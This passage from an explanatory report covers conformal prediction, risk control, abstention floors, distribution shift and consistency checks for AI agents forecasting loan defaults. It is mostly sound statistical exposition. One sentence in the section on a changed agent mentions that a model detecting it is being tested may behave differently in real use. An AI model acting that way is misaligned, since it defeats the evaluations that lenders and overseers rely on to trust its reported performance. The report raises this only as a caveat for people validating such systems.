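Conformal prediction and risk control widen an agent's answers, or withhold some of them, until its record on past cases supports the target error rate. The tests in the previous section only evaluate the agent as it is, so a lender relying on them alone would have to reject an agent that fails.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

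Suppose the lender wants the agent to predict each borrower's income next year, with a range that contains the true figure at least 90% of the time. The risk target α is then 10%. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, has four steps:

1. The lender sets aside past cases with known results that played no part in building the agent. Suppose there are n = 99 of these calibration cases.
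2. The agent predicts the income in each case, and the lender gives each prediction an error score. The simplest score is the gap between the predicted and the actual income.
3. The lender sorts the scores and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the cut-off is the 90th smallest gap. Suppose it is $4,000.
4. For a new borrower, the answer is the set of all incomes whose score would not exceed the cut-off. If the agent predicts $50,000, the range runs from $46,000 to $54,000.

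To see why this works, add the new borrower to the 99 old ones. Exchangeability means that one could shuffle the 100 cases without changing their joint distribution, so the new borrower's gap is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. The range contains the true income if the new gap ranks 90th or lower among the 100, which has a probability of 90%. In general, if no two scores are equal,

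$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{set contains the truth}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any distribution of incomes and any agent. But the old and new cases must be alike, including in what information the agent has about them. If the old borrowers' later incomes were in the language model's training data, or the agent can find them with a search, its gaps on the old cases will be too small and the cut-off too low. This leak, which also makes backtests unreliable, would invalidate the guarantee.

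The method also needs at least nine cases for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of cases, so the range has to be infinite.

Even with enough cases, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the lender might have drawn. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, a lender with 1,000 calibration cases will typically have true coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the truth) between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points. A lender that wants assurance about its own cut-off needs a guarantee with a separate δ for the risk of an unlucky draw, as in Bates and colleagues' definition.

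The choice of score doesn't affect the guarantee, but it largely determines whether the ranges are useful. With the simple gap, every borrower gets a range $8,000 wide. If the agent also estimates its own uncertainty for each borrower, the lender can divide the gap by that estimate, and a freelancer will get a wider range than a civil servant. If the estimates are random noise, the coverage will still be 90%, but the wide ranges will go to borrowers at random.

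### Sets of answers for yes-or-no events

For a default there are only two possible answers, so a set can contain "repay", "default" or both. Suppose the lender uses Forecaster B's 100 loans as calibration cases, and scores each forecast as 1 minus the probability that B gave to what happened. The 78 low-risk loans that were repaid score 0.025, the 12 flagged loans that were repaid score 0.4, the 8 flagged loans that defaulted score 0.6, and the 2 low-risk loans that defaulted score 0.975. New loans with the same two forecasts then get these sets:

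| Risk target α | Cut-off | Loans with a 2.5% forecast | Loans with a 40% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.4 | repay | repay |
| 10% or 5% | 0.6 | repay | repay or default |
| 1% | 0.975 | repay or default | repay or default |

With an allowed error rate of 11%, the prediction sets are valid but miss every default. At 5%, the lender gets a definite answer for the low-risk loans and "repay or default" for the rest, which adds nothing to what it already knew. B's original 40% estimate was more informative because it is four times the base rate.

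A better score would not remove this limit. If a borrower's chance of default is 40% given everything the agent can find out, the single answer "repay" is right only 60% of the time, so a set that is right 95% of the time for such borrowers has to contain both answers. The guarantee is an average over all borrowers, so a few sets can still contain a single answer. If every borrower had a 50% chance of default, a 95% guarantee would allow a single answer in at most one case in ten. Conformal sets are more useful for quantities, or for questions with many possible answers, where ruling out most of them helps.

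### From coverage to other kinds of error

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors other than a set that misses the truth. Suppose the agent lists a borrower's debts from a file full of bank statements, and includes an item if its confidence exceeds some cut-off. The loss is the share of the real debts that the list misses. As the lender lowers the cut-off, the list gets longer and the loss can only fall. The lender picks the shortest lists for which the average loss $\hat R$ on $n$ past files satisfies

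$$\hat R \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

With 1,000 files and a target of 10%, the average loss on the past files must be at most 9.91%. This limit is slightly below the target to allow for the worst case, in which the agent misses every debt in the new file. The expected loss on the new file is then at most the target α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this procedure is the same as split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 if a set misses the truth and 0 otherwise.

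*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026) gives a way to improve any valid rule of this kind. The method still assumes that the cases are exchangeable, the loss is bounded, a more cautious setting never increases the loss, and the most cautious setting always meets the target.

The lender's most natural use violates the third assumption. The lender wants the agent to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and to be wrong in at most 5% of the cases it answers. Raising the threshold can increase this error rate. If the agent answers ten cases and gets one wrong, its error rate is 10%, but if a higher threshold withholds one of the correct answers, the rate rises to 11%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, without the assumption, the ordinary procedure's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

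Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses a simple rule for this problem: use the lowest threshold at which the error rate among answered past cases was at most α. His result implies that

$$P(\text{answered and wrong}) \;\le\; \alpha\,P(\text{answered}) + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the furthest that the threshold can move, counted in cases, when someone removes one past case from the data. Suppose α is 5%, there are 999 past cases, and $K$ averages 5. The last term is then 0.95%. If the agent answers 80% of cases, it answers at most 4.95% of all cases wrongly, which is 6.2% of those it answers. The lender can make up for the excess by aiming below 5%.

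$K$ is small if the agent's confidence ranks its answers well, because the error rate then crosses the target at one clear point. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, and its overall error rate is close to the target, changing a single case can shift the threshold a lot. An agent with poor discrimination therefore gets a weaker guarantee.

The known guarantees are looser for losses that rise and fall arbitrarily. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds the excess over the target by a term of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, where $m$ is the number of settings the user tries and $n$ is the number of cases. With 200 settings and 1,000 cases, this term is about 0.07, ignoring constant factors, which is too large to be useful for a 5% target.

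### Three uses with language models

Language models write free text, so there is no short list of possible answers from which to build a prediction set. Researchers have adapted the methods in three main ways.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) samples many answers to each question and keeps those that score well with a verifier, a program or model that checks outputs. It uses past questions to set the cut-off score. The guarantee is that the remaining set contains at least one correct answer at the chosen rate, but the user still has to work out which one it is. If all the samples are wrong on 15% of questions, no cut-off can give 90% coverage, because a cut-off can only remove answers. For a question such as "who employs this borrower now?", a set of two candidates might save a loan officer some time.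 For "will this borrower default?", a set of two would contain both "yes" and "no", so it wouldn't help.

Another approach removes doubtful claims from a longer text. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto, described in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), splits a response into claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a cut-off. It guarantees that every remaining claim is true in a chosen share of responses, such as 90%. Noh and colleagues' version starts with the most credible claim and adds others as long as the product of their scores stays above the cut-off. If four claims in a credit report score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running product is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.9 keeps the first three. Noh and colleagues average the scores from several language models because better scores let the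 method keep more true claims.

This guarantee covers false claims but not missing ones, so an empty report satisfies it, and a report can omit the borrower's bankruptcy and still satisfy it. Setting the cut-off also requires someone to label past claims as true or false. They can label "the borrower changed jobs in March" immediately, but have to wait two years to label "the borrower will repay". The method therefore suits the evidence in an agent's report better than the forecast at the end.

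The third use is abstention, where the agent either gives an answer for the whole case or gives none. It works for yes-or-no forecasts and needs only a confidence level and a result for each past case, so the lender can treat an agent's complete run as one answer.

### Coverage on average and for each kind of case

All the guarantees so far are averages over cases. At a target of 11%, B's sets covered 90% of the loans and none of the defaults. The lender can get a stronger guarantee by setting a separate cut-off for each outcome, so that the sets cover 90% of the loans that default and 90% of those that don't. For B's ten past defaults, the cut-off is the tenth smallest score, 0.975. For the 90 repaid loans, it is the 82nd smallest, 0.4. Every loan then gets the set "repay or default", because B's forecasts don't separate the two outcomes well enough to give single answers at that level,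 a problem that can't be seen from the average guarantee.

Separate cut-offs also work for groups that the lender can identify in advance, such as employees and the self-employed. Each group needs its own calibration cases, so a lender with 1,000 past loans in 20 equal groups has only 50 per group.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every combination of characteristics. Barber and colleagues explain why no method can guarantee this and still give useful ranges, unless it makes assumptions about the data. If characteristics such as income vary continuously, the lender has probably never seen a borrower exactly like the new one. Unless it assumes that similar borrowers behave similarly, it can't rule out that borrowers with exactly these characteristics behave quite differently from borrowers with similar ones. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar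 impossibility results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

Even the weaker goal of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires ranges built for about 99.5% coverage overall. In the worst case, every miss falls in the same tenth, so ranges that miss 0.5% of all borrowers miss 5% of that tenth. The requirement is less strict if the lender restricts the groups, for example to borrowers who are similar by some measure of distance. How much wider the ranges must be then depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

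Recent remedies all restrict or relax the goal. Noh and colleagues calibrate a separate cut-off for each group of documents, such as each type of medical question, which causes small groups to lose more true claims. The 2025 paper on $L^k$-coverage aims to control a norm of the coverage, a kind of average that can give large shortfalls more weight than small ones.

Ye and colleagues let the cut-off vary smoothly with chosen features of the question, such as its difficulty. In a simulation with a 10% error target and ten levels of difficulty, a single cut-off made too many errors on the hard questions and was needlessly cautious on the easy ones, while their method kept the error rate close to 10% at every level. The guarantee covers only the features that the user includes. If the lender includes income but not region, the sets can still miss the true outcome too often in one region. Ye and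 colleagues also offer a version whose guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set, but as stated, that guarantee averages over all questions, so it adds no assurance about the hard ones.

### The abstention floor

An agent that abstains can reach a lower error rate than one that answers everything, but there is a limit to how few cases it can withhold. Let μ be its error rate if it answers every case, and let $p$ be the share of cases it answers. To meet the target, its wrong answers can make up at most $\alpha p$ of all cases. The remaining errors must be among the withheld cases, which make up $1-p$ of the total, and each withheld case can remove at most one error. Therefore

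$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Forecaster B's best yes-or-no prediction is "will repay" for every loan, which is wrong for 10%. With a 5% target, the floor is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. To reach it, B would have to withhold only loans that go on to default. B can't do this, because the 20 flagged loans all have the same forecast and only 8 of them default. If B withholds $x$ of them at random, it removes $0.4x$ errors on average, so it needs

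$$\frac{10-0.4x}{100-x} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 14.3$$

B has to withhold 14.3% of the loans on average, and most of these borrowers would have repaid. The extra 9 percentage points result from imperfect ranking. If B's figures are the true probabilities, no agent with the same information could do better.

Forecaster A gives every loan the same forecast, so withholding some forecasts leaves its error rate at 10%. The next table compares the two forecasters with the floor.

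| Target | Floor | B withholds | A withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 100% |
| 2.5% | 7.7% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |

At 1%, B can't answer at all, because even its low-risk loans default 2.5% of the time. The floor can therefore quickly rule out a target, but it can't show that a target is achievable.

An average error rate can hide a group of much riskier answers. In the 5% row, B answers "will repay" on about six of the flagged loans, each with a 40% chance of being wrong, because its low error rate on the other 80 keeps the average within the target. A lender that doesn't want this can use a plain confidence threshold, which treats all 20 flagged loans alike. B then withholds its answer on 20% of the loans and errs on 2.5% of the rest. How strict the target should be depends on how much errors and withheld answers cost the lender.

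Agents with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many answers they must withhold. To meet a 5% error target on the GAIA benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash must withhold at least 16.6% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro at least 19.8%. But Flash's stated confidence is less reliable for telling which of its answers are right, so in practice it might have to withhold more than Pro.

Kotte gives a slightly more general floor, $(\mu-\alpha)/(M-\alpha)$, where $M$ is the largest loss a single case can have. If an agent never gets more than a third of a form wrong, withholding a form removes less error than withholding a completely wrong answer would, so the agent must withhold more forms for the same μ and α. For yes-or-no forecasts, $M$ is 1 and the two formulas agree.

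### How many language models qualified

The floor assumes that the agent's error rates are known, but the lender has only a sample and must use it to show that the error rate among answered cases is below the target. Kotte's procedure tests confidence thresholds from highest to lowest and stops at the first failure. It can approve a threshold that misses the target only if the highest such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The lender can therefore try many thresholds without the usual correction for multiple tests.

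The choice of statistical bound can also determine whether forecasts meet a target. Suppose B's 2.5% forecasts apply to 1,000 past loans, of which 25 defaulted, and δ is 10%. Hoeffding's bound, which ignores how much the errors vary, adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed 2.5%, giving 6.4%. That fails a 5% target, and the lender would need about 2,400 loans with the same default rate to pass. The empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variation, gives 4.4% and passes with the original 1,000 loans.

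Kotte compared these bounds with the betting test on 716 configurations: 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, each tested at four strict targets between 5% and 20%. The six models are open-weight and have 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The betting test did best, but it certified only about 11% of the configurations. The configurations overlap, since a combination that qualifies at 5% will normally qualify at the other three targets.

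The models' own error rates explain most of the failures. The next table gives the average error of the five smaller models on four of the eight datasets, and the floor for a 10% target.

| Task | Error if the model answers everything | Minimum share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from documents | 3% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice humanities questions | 33% | 26% |
| Finding names in news articles | 36% | 28% |
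| Answering questions from Google searches | 80% | 78% |

Of the 88 configurations in which errors varied little from case to case, 72 were certified, compared with only 8 of the other 628. Larger models helped because they made fewer errors. The 72-billion-parameter model was wrong on 24% of the name-finding task, compared with 42% for the smallest model of the same family. The larger model qualified at a target error rate of 25%, and at 30% it didn't have to withhold anything. At a target of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the name-finding combinations, but few lenders would want a guarantee that allows the agent to be wrong 40% of the time.

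None of the 80 certificates missed its target on held-out cases from the same dataset, and across five random splits of the data, 1 of 409 did. Most thresholds failed when Kotte applied them to a different dataset.

On seven of the eight datasets, the score that best ranked right answers above wrong ones was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. Its AUROC on those seven ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly on average, but nothing was certified with the combination that had not been certified with a single score.

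Kotte's paper is a single-author preprint, and the models it tests are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Stronger models should qualify more often on tasks such as extracting fields or finding names. The lender can't expect the same improvement in its default forecasts, because part of the error comes from events that haven't happened yet.

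## When does a statistical guarantee stop holding?

Conformal prediction and risk control assume that old and new cases are exchangeable. A lender can't count on this for long, because its applicants change, its own decisions affect who defaults and whose outcomes it sees, and its supplier updates the agent.

### When the cases change

Kotte tested language models on different datasets from the ones they were calibrated on. Some were calibrated on finding names in news articles and tested on social media posts or Wikipedia, while others were calibrated on trivia questions and tested on Google queries. The target was an error rate of 10% among answered cases. Fixed confidence thresholds missed it in 14 of 16 runs. Adaptive thresholds, which change after each result, also missed it in 14 runs, at all seven step sizes tested. In the few runs that met the target, the models answered almost nothing.

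No method could have done much better. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so the abstention floor required them to withhold at least a third of their answers on the easiest transfer and 82% on the hardest. Kotte also tried a monitor that receives the result of every case, including the withheld ones. It never missed the target, but only because it certified no answers. On an easier task, extracting fields from documents, the same monitor let one model answer 65% of cases, all correctly.

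The adaptive half of the experiment has a separate weakness as evidence. The update rule printed in Kotte's paper lowers the confidence threshold after an error, when it should raise it, so a model that has just been wrong answers more cases. In six of the 16 runs, the adaptive method withheld answers in 5% of cases or fewer, as one would expect from such a rule. The same doubt applies to Kotte's better result for gradual change, where adaptation cut the number of failures from 15 of 25 configurations to one.

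### Adjusting after each error

The original adaptive method moves in the right direction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build each set of answers at an error level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every result:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target α of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next set. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays steady only when one set in ten misses.

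The level can't drift far. Below zero, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The adjustments therefore add up to a limited total, which gives a bound on the average error after $T$ cases:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

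This bound holds for any sequence of cases, with no assumption about how they change, but it is only useful after many cases. If the lender starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 loans the average error could still be 28%, and the lender needs about 9,050 loans to be sure the average is within 2 percentage points of the target. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

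Gibbs and Candès tried the method on historical stock prices, using it to predict a range for each day's volatility. Ranges with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed near 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès show results for four of 12 stocks, which they chose because the fixed method clearly failed on them.

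A method can also meet its long-run target without making useful predictions. The lender could meet a 10% error target exactly by giving nine borrowers in ten the set "repay or default" and the tenth an empty set, which is always wrong. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, point out that a period of severe errors after a sudden change may barely affect the overall average if long stable periods surround it, so they also report results for the worst stretch of 100 or 250 cases. The adaptive method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) has bounds on coverage over shorter periods, provided that the errors vary smoothly enough.

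### When the results come late

A stock's volatility is known the next day, but the lender waits two years for a loan's result. El Halabi and Brandt show that a delay of τ cases in effect splits the adaptive rule into τ separate sequences, each learning from every τ-th case. The bound on the average becomes τ times as loose.

A lender that makes 100 loans a month makes 2,400 loans during a two-year delay. With the same step size as before, the lender would need about 21.7 million loans, or 18,000 years of lending, to be sure of an average within 2 points of the target. Without the delay, it would need seven and a half years. These are worst cases, and the average may get that close much sooner, but the lender has no guarantee that it will.

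How much a delay matters depends on how long old errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the system's memory, which in their simplest simulation is the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37% of its starting value. If the lender's errors have a memory of 12 months and results take 24 months to arrive, the ratio is 2 and only about 14% of the correlation is left by then. The ratio predicted performance well in that simulation, but less well in simulations where errors grew and shrank in waves or conditions switched abruptly between states. All the evidence comes from simulated errors.

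### Reweighting past cases

If the lender knows how its applicants have changed, it can correct for the change without waiting for new results. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each past case by how much more common its characteristics are among new cases than among old ones. Suppose 80% of the lender's past borrowers were employees and 20% were self-employed, and new applicants are split evenly. Each past employee gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each self-employed borrower gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The lender then computes its cut-off from the weighted scores. The uneven weights make the cut-off less precise. By a standard formula, 1,000 weighted past loans give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones.

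Gibbs and Candès name two conditions for this weighting to work. The relation between characteristics and outcomes must stay the same, and the lender must know the weights or estimate them very accurately. A recession violates the first condition, because a borrower with the same file becomes more likely to default. If the default rate changes but defaulters still look like earlier defaulters, the lender can use a different set of weights. For example, if the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, each past default gets a weight of 2 and each past repayment a weight of 0.89. However, the lender would have to know the new default rate to calculate these weights, and it won't know that rate until the two years are over.

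On the second condition, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that approximately correct weights still give approximately correct coverage. Large weights are a bigger problem. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group has a weight of 21 and everyone else has a weight of 0.99, as would happen if the group grew from about 0.05% to 1% of cases. Bounds that depend on the largest weight then treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, so 1,000 loans would count as 48. The paper develops sharper bounds for such cases, but no weight can make up for a kind of borrower that is missing from the past data.

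### Predictions that change the outcome

The changes discussed so far had causes unrelated to the agent, but a prediction can also influence the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect. In one example, a bank predicts an elevated risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard rate, and for every percentage point of predicted risk, the lender raises the price enough to add half a point to the actual default rate. An agent calibrated on past loans at the standard rate predicts 10%, so the lender raises the price and 15% default. After recalibration, the agent predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With repeated recalibration, the predicted and actual rates both converge on 20%. The agent then looks perfectly calibrated, but the higher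 price caused half of the defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it influences would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, if each percentage point added to a lender's predicted default rate raised the actual rate by more than one point, the predictions would keep climbing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends their result to any learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

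A stable prediction isn't necessarily useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points end up at the model with the highest loss. A wrong forecast can also score better than an accurate one, as in another example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here. A coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each point by which the forecast differs from 50% moves the true chance a quarter of a point in the same direction. A forecast of 63.3% is exactly right. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to only 65%, but its expected Brier score is slightly better (0.230 against 0.232) because it has made the coin more predictable. A lender that picks agents by Brier score could therefore favour one whose forecasts push borrowers towards default.

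*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that a prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If an agent warns of a default and the lender responds with a payment holiday, the borrower may repay, and the records will show a false alarm. It would be better to ask the agent how likely default is at a given price and with a given kind of help. To calibrate those answers, the lender needs records of past loans to similar borrowers on each set of terms.

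### Loans the lender never made

Suppose the lender refuses the 20 loans in 100 that Forecaster B flags. It sees results only for the other 80, of which 2.5% default. If the default rate among flagged borrowers fell from 40% to 10%, its records would look the same, and the lender would keep refusing people who would mostly repay. Reweighting can't help, because the records contain no flagged borrowers to reweight.

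Kotte proves that if a system sees results only for the cases it answers, and cases can change in any way, no procedure that ever gives an answer can guarantee its error rate. The first answer may be wrong, which makes the error rate 100%. Kotte's remedy is full feedback, where the system also sees results for the cases it doesn't answer. Even then, the monitor certifies only average performance over past cases, so the system can still do worse on the next case after a sudden change.

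The lender can get some of the missing results by approving a random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse. If it approved 100 of these loans and 40 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate of the whole group to within about 10 percentage points, but it would lose money on those 40 loans. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies the same trade-off for forecasters that receive an outcome only if they request it.

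### A changed agent

A calibration test covers the whole system, including the language model, the prompt, the tools and the data sources. Even a small change, such as reworded instructions, can lower the system's accuracy. If a credit register changes its format and the agent falls back on web searches, the lender is using a different system from the one tested, even though the model is unchanged. Kotte recommends validating guarantees separately for each deployment's software setup.

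The lender can estimate the effect of an update before any new loan matures by running the old and new versions on the same recent applications. Each changed answer adds at most one error, so if no answer changes across 299 applications, the lender can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate has risen by less than one percentage point. Agents whose answers vary from run to run will rarely pass such a strict test, and the lender then has to recalibrate. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave differently in real use.

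Guarantees for single steps can't simply be combined into a guarantee for the whole run, because the steps depend on each other, as Lin and colleagues measured. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% over 20 steps, however the steps depend on each other, the lender would need an error rate of at most 0.25% at each step, and a conformal set at that level requires at least 399 calibration cases. It's easier to calibrate on complete runs.

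### What to record and when to stop

For every case, the lender should record the versions of the model, prompt and tools, the documents the agent retrieved, the forecast and its confidence, the decision and price, and the date the result is due. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that it may be infeasible to track every prediction until its outcome arrives. If the lender can follow only some loans, it should choose them at random. If it instead loses touch with borrowers who move away, it may miss a disproportionate number of defaults.

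The lender should also decide in advance which changes end the guarantee:

| Change | Does the guarantee survive? | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt, tool or data source | No | Compare versions on recent applications, then recalibrate |
| Different mix of familiar borrowers | Only with new weights | Reweight past loans |
| A new kind of borrower | Not for that group | Withhold answers until results arrive |
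| More defaults among similar borrowers | No | Withhold more answers and recalibrate on recent loans |
| New prices or approval rules | No | Collect results under the new rules |

Some of these changes show up quickly. If the agent normally withholds 20 answers in 100 and withholds 35 in 100 one month, chance alone would produce that increase less than once in a thousand months. But a recession can raise defaults without changing anything in the files, and then the lender has to wait for loan outcomes to detect the change.

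Suppose the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and the lender runs a betting test from the first loan after the change. This time the lender bets that the error rate is above 5%. Each error doubles its imaginary money, each correct answer reduces it by about 5%, and the alarm sounds when $1 has become $20. This takes about 160 results on average, or less than two months of lending. But each result arrives two years after the loan, so the alarm sounds after almost 26 months. By then the lender has made about 2,560 loans, with about 130 more errors than it had allowed for.

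Using early defaults can shorten the wait for an alarm, but it can also mislead the lender. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that a betting monitor can process late results in the order they arrive only if the delay does not depend on the outcome. Defaults arrive before repayments, so a lender that counted results as they came in would overestimate its error rate at first. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this. If a fifth of defaults occur in the first six months, the error rate at that age rises from 1% to 2%. The test then needs a little over 800 loans, and the alarm comes after about 14 months, with about 70 extra errors among the loans already made.

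## Can a prediction be checked before the outcome is known?

Suppose the agent reports a 40% risk that a borrower will default. It gives three reasons: the borrower earns $4,000 a month, the repayments would take up 35% of this, and a local newspaper has reported that the borrower's employer will probably close its factory. The lender can check the income, the percentage and the newspaper report right away, but has to wait two years to learn whether the borrower defaults. Even then, one result won't show whether 40% was the right figure.

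### What the lender can check today

| Part of the report | Check | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Open each document and confirm that it concerns this borrower | The document is wrong or out of date |
| Quotations | Search the document for the exact words | The words mean something else in context |
| Arithmetic | Recalculate from the same inputs | The inputs are wrong |
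| Code | Run it on cases with known answers | The code fails on other cases |
| Base rates | Compare the average forecast with the past default rate | The high forecasts went to the wrong borrowers |
| Logical coherence | Compare forecasts for related events | The forecasts fit together but are wrong |

Ordinary software can do much of this checking without a language model, so it won't repeat the agent's misreadings. But a mechanical check covers only what someone thought to include. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list. It also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. A machine-checked proof, which the next section discusses, can cover every input.

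To check the forecasts against the base rate, the lender adds up the predicted probabilities of default. If they total 25 for 100 loans, the agent is predicting 25 defaults. About ten borrowers in 100 have defaulted in the past, so the forecasts are probably too high unless something such as a recession explains the difference. Forecasters A and B both pass this check because each predicts ten defaults, although only B can distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones.

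### Coherence checks

Let A be the event that the factory closes and B the event that the borrower defaults. The agent gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B given A) = 0.5 and, when the lender asks separately, P(A and B) = 0.4. These can't all stand, because the first two imply

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\times P(B \mid A) = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

The check doesn't show which figure is wrong. The 0.4 would be right if the chance of closure were 80%, or if the chance of default after a closure were 67%.

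Anyone who could bet at these odds would make a guaranteed profit. A trader pays 30 cents for a contract worth 50 cents if the factory closes. If it closes, the trader spends the 50 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the borrower defaults. The trader has then paid 30 cents for a $1 payout if both events happen. The agent values the same payout at 40 cents, so the trader sells it to the agent at that price and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

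Changing the 0.4 to 0.3 removes the contradiction but doesn't make the forecasts accurate. The figures 0.06, 0.5 and 0.03 are just as coherent, and they imply that the factory will probably stay open. A forecaster who gave B's 80 low-risk loans a 97.5% chance of default and a 2.5% chance of repayment would also be coherent, but badly wrong.

### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherence could serve as an early sign of accuracy. They wrote ten checks, including the product rule above. Other checks require that an event and its opposite add up to 100%, or that a reworded question gets the same answer. One of their two scores is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a particular kind of market. If $p$ is the forecast for an event and $q$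 the forecast for its opposite, the score is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

If an agent gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, the two forecasts add up to 110% instead of 100%. Their inconsistency score is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failure. The same ten-point error scores higher when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For example, a 1% chance of default and an 89% chance of repayment add up to 90% and score 0.057.

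The researchers ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions. On at least half of the checks, o1-mini, then one of OpenAI's better reasoning models, failed in at least 45% of cases. On questions from forecasting platforms, it failed the check comparing its forecasts for an event and its opposite 58% of the time, and the product rule check 41% of the time.

Models that broke the product rule less also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. But the 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations in the study. On the news questions, the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36, meaning that less consistent models tended to predict better. Combining all ten checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the score. The models' error rates on a college-level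 knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Consistency therefore seems to provide some information that the knowledge test doesn't, but the evidence comes from a small group of 2024 models. Consistency checks could help a lender choose between agents, but they don't show which of an agent's forecasts are wrong.

Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more accurate or better on other checks. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks but fails the product rule.

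### Reconciling forecasts that conflict

Suppose the agent gives a borrower a 12% chance of default within one year and an 8% chance within two. These forecasts contradict each other, because the two-year risk includes the risk of default in the first year. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 10%. If the true risks are 4% and 8%, this makes the two-year forecast worse, because it was already right, but the total squared error still falls from 0.0064 to 0.0040. For rules of this kind, the total error is guaranteed to fall, but a lender that uses only the two-year forecast has no guarantee that it will improve.

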